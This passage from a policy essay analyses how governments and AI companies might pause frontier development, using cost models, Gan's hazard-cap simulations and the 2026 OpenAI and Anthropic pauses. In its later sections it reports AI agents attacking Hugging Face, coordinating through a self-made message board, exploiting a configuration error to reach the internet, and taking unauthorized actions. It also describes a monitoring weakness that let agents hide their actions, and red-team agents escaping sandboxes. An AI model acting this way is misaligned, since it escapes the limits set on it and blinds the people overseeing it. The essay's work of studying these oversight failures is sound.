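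Barrett and Dannenberg's result is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its strength for AI. A simple contribution game also leaves out some features of the AI race. Companies and states compete for a prize, which makes cooperation harder. But only a few of them lead the field, and they can watch and respond to each other over many years, which makes cooperation easier.

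Conitzer suggests a clear red line, which could replace the unknown threshold with an agreed one. Developers might promise, for example, not to let an AI system design its successor without human involvement. Crossing this line slightly would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe alone would not keep developers from crossing it. The line would restrain a developer only if its rivals could see the breach and would respond by ending their own restraint or imposing a penalty.

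## Rules that keep later choices open

A red line restrains AI developers only if someone can detect a breach and respond to it. A government can prepare to do both without slowing AI, and such preparation is one of several options between full precaution now and doing nothing. Waiting here means delaying restraint while AI development continues, except where a company is holding back its own models.

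### Paying for the ability to stop

In the two-date example, with perfect evidence, waiting costs 2.4 + 17.6h on average, where h is the chance that a real harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime. The ability to act quickly lowers h. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the average cost of waiting falls from 11.2 to 5.9, so the government should pay up to 5.3 for this ability, even though there is a four-in-five chance that the risk is unreal and the ability will not be needed.

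| h without the capacity | h with it | Lowest cost without it | Lowest cost with it | What the capacity is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 12 (act now) | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 12 (act now) | 12 (act now) | 0 |

The capacity is worth most to a government that would otherwise have to act now, but it is worth nothing if waiting would still be too dangerous even with it, as in the bottom row.

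If a real harm has a 2 percent chance per month of becoming unavoidable, an h of 0.5 means that about 35 months pass before a precaution takes effect, and an h of 0.2 means about 11. Saving a month has the same value whether monitoring brings evidence sooner or trained inspectors and ready-made legal powers shorten the time from evidence to action.

An untested capacity may fail when the government needs it. If it has a one-in-five chance of failing, which would leave h at 0.5, it is worth 4.2 instead of 5.3, so a drill that found and fixed every fault would be worth about 1.1. A government might also use its powers needlessly. In the example, the benefit would disappear if the government imposed a precaution in more than 55 percent of the cases in which the risk is not real.

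OpenAI built a small version of such a capacity for its own research in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

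Outside tests suggest that such systems need checking. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

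No company can build a mechanism for slowing AI development that also covers its rivals. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta therefore signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build one that could slow the most advanced development if needed (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down today could still sign it, because it leaves open when to use the mechanism.

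### Promises triggered by evidence

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if particular evidence appears. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. When the company determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached this level, it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Such a promise imposes little burden if the evidence never appears, and people can agree to it even if they disagree about how close the danger is.

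The trigger has to be clear enough that others can tell when the developer should act. OpenAI has also promised to respond to an "unacceptable safety risk" with measures that include slowing or stopping development, but the company decides what is unacceptable. In November 2026 its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific rule based on levels of capability. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to show that it has reliable protections against the risks of the next level before moving up to it. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

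OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A low perplexity alone also doesn't show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or would try to escape control.

Even a clear trigger may be checked too late. A promise to test models before release would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments earlier, when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally.

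Whoever made the promise may also break or revise it when it becomes expensive to keep. Suppose a government with h at 0.2 relies on a company to take the precaution when the evidence arrives, and nobody acts if the company does not. If the company keeps its word with probability r, waiting has an expected cost of 20 − 14.08r. Acting now costs 12, so waiting is better only if r is above about 57 percent.

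Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models. It used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

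The company's reasons concern what its rivals would do. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, it argued in June that the world should preserve the option to slow down, but said it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Tech Trenches has described the June pledge as one "that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one competitor will always refuse.

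An unconditional promise to stop could make a catastrophe more likely if a careless developer takes the place of a careful one. But a conditional promise gives a government less reason to wait. If Anthropic has only an even chance of holding a significant lead when the evidence arrives, r is at most 50 percent, which is below the break-even point. The promise also needs to define "significant lead", because otherwise a company can choose a measure that suits it. A promise to stop if rivals stop is more useful when someone can verify what all the developers are doing, which is another reason to pay for monitoring early.

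Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would know when it had reached that point.

### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator could instead limit the danger directly. Gan studies one that promises to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and to delay no level of AI capability by more than a certain number of months. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead. The regulator has to commit to its rules before it knows how productive safety research is.

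In Gan's scenario, going from automated coding to AI better than top experts takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator allows a delay of 12 months and caps the hazard at 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. This is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

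Gan again assumes that safety research is productive enough for a one-year pause to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take 17.2 months. The two promises allow 30 months in total. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, 30 months would be too short, and the company could not keep both promises under any rule.

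A real company also has to spend some of those months developing AI. Gan proposes that it spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the full-speed development path one year late. This is possible because the company's computing power quadruples during the year. Development that would have taken half of its computing power now takes one eighth, and the rest can go to safety research or customers.

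The table compares three versions of this plan. Productivity is a multiple of Gan's assumed value.

| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Value of services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of computing power into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |
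| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

If productivity is only 0.69, the first plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not determine whether any plan would work.

The first plan leaves customers without services for 30 months, so they lose all of the value from the first two years. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the total value because AI services become much more valuable later. At full speed, the services are worth nearly 14 times as much over five years as over the first two. A company that needs revenue this year might not survive this plan. The percentages also exclude the chance that a catastrophe ends the services, which makes full speed look better for customers than it is.

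If better evidence let a regulator rule out productivity below the assumed value, it could keep the guarantee under the second plan, and customers would lose 4.1 percent instead of 13 percent. Research into how well safety research works is therefore valuable even if it makes no AI system safer.

These figures are based on judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent chances of catastrophe and the year of allowable delay. Gan also assumed, for example, that computing power doubles every six months and that safety knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, the first plan would fail even at the assumed productivity. A lower estimate of the danger does not change the productivity requirements if the cap is tightened in proportion. For someone who puts the full-speed risk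 at 10 percent, the corresponding cap is about 0.4 percent a month for all three companies.

The monthly cap alone also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. Companies that stayed at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk is low under Gan's plans because the hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. A limit on the total hazard over the period would control the risk more directly.

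### If safety research disappoints

A cap holds the danger fixed and lets the delay vary. The version Gan simulates delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In either of the last two cases, a government that had promised a one-year delay would come under pressure to raise the cap.

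Rules about computing power instead fix the delay in advance and let the danger vary. Gan sets several such rules so that each would delay development by about a year, and assumes that safety research achieves nothing.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A 12-month pause at the start | Falls by 4.7 points |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | Rises by 5.4 points |
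| Companies may use only models at least 21 months old for AI research | Rises by 16.8 points |

The last two rules make companies spend longer with dangerous models. The early pause keeps companies at a fairly harmless level while their computing power grows, so they then pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit could disappear if very fast progress is more dangerous than Gan assumes, since the unused computing power might allow a sudden jump.

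If safety research works, minimum shares are one of the more dependable rules. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, they lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Restricting research to older models has an effect that ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

Three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a government that waits for strong evidence may have little time to use its powers. With safety research continuing at its usual rate, another month of pause lowers the total risk only if it starts before month 15.9. After that, the company's model is so dangerous that the extra research can't make up for the risk of holding it for another month.

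Waiting can still be right if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. In one of Gan's variants, research is three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. A 12-month pause then works best if it begins at month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. But if the government also has to keep the hazard below 0.15 a month, the pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. With an earlier pause, the company would learn too little that still applied to the final models, and with a later one, it would break the limit before pausing. An if-then commitment would leave a window of about ten weeks in which to detect the danger and stop development.

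### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused parts of their work in 2026, though for much less than a year. OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. In May and June, the company had begun training several research models without internet access and, in many cases, without any way to communicate with each other. The agents set up a message board anyway. METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

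OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Early evidence that Astra was skilled at cyberattacks was one reason for these steps. OpenAI found gaps in its monitoring, which had focused on the internal use and reinforcement learning of its most advanced models and had not covered every use of tools in research. It resumed the training after tightening security and extending the monitoring, but a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. Its largest planned training run also stayed on hold while OpenAI looked for more evidence of safe behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August.

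In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

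Anthropic's summer pause also followed unauthorised actions by its models. During tests, the models had been running without their normal safeguards against cyberattacks, and in one case an outside company's test environment was set up wrongly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Such criteria make a pause less likely to drag on, which matters to people who fear that a temporary restriction will become permanent. But Anthropic both chose the criteria and judged whether the teams had met them.

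In these three cases, the companies learned from failures small enough to survive, much as society does in Gans's model of reversible adoption. They learned mostly about security. The pauses provide little evidence about whether researchers could give a much more capable system the goal of behaving safely, or whether a company would stop for a year.

Anthropic postponed its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027 because it wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident triggered the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was moving sensitive models to isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January.

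Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify this delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when to resume. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month. The post takes this as evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

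The delay is also short. In September, Amodei argued that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In Gan's scenario, if every leading company paused for six weeks at the start and continued safety research at the usual rate, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 71 percent. A two-year pause would lower it to about 18 percent.

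A company can also hold back a finished model. In August Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal system that appeared more powerful than its best public one. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of the risk of serious misalignment from "very low" to "low", but was not slowing development broadly. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but does less to reduce the danger of using it inside the company, including to build the next model.

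### From company pauses to law

Amodei's first essay proposed three steps for slowing the whole industry. First, companies would give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because they can check whether a company is keeping its promises.

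Amodei's second essay asks for laws, including one that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait would give people time to study the model, and a regulator could extend it. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. Amodei sees this as a first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human involvement. The rule depends on telling safety research apart from work that makes models more capable, and in the voluntary version Anthropic makes that distinction itself.

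Another proposed law would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model if the model has reached a certain capability and the company lacks matching safeguards. This is an if-then commitment that the company could not revise on its own. Amodei leaves the exact thresholds to the regulator. Zvi supports the proposed audits and risk reports but doubts they would have much effect, because an uncooperative company could write a report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also thinks companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

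Altman and Brockman's plan is less specific about enforcement. It does not describe the government's role or the consequences for a company that breaks the rules. Yet companies may need the government's help even to cooperate voluntarily, since an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

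Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation to keep out competitors, as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, alleged in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Who is right depends partly on where the rules set their thresholds, since a threshold low enough to cover start-ups would protect the leading companies more than one that applied only to the most capable models.

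President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's argument is strongest if the winner takes everything and China would not slow down too. Amodei partly shares this concern, so he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down.

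Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The delay shows that a company can restrain itself without a common rule, but companies may not restrain themselves enough, because each bears only part of the harm it might cause.

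A government could reject a slowdown today and still build the mechanism that the employees' letter requested. But the mechanism would lower h only if whoever controlled it was willing to use it. In the two-date example with h at 0.2, someone who thought a future president was less than 57 percent likely to act on clear evidence should prefer restraint now.
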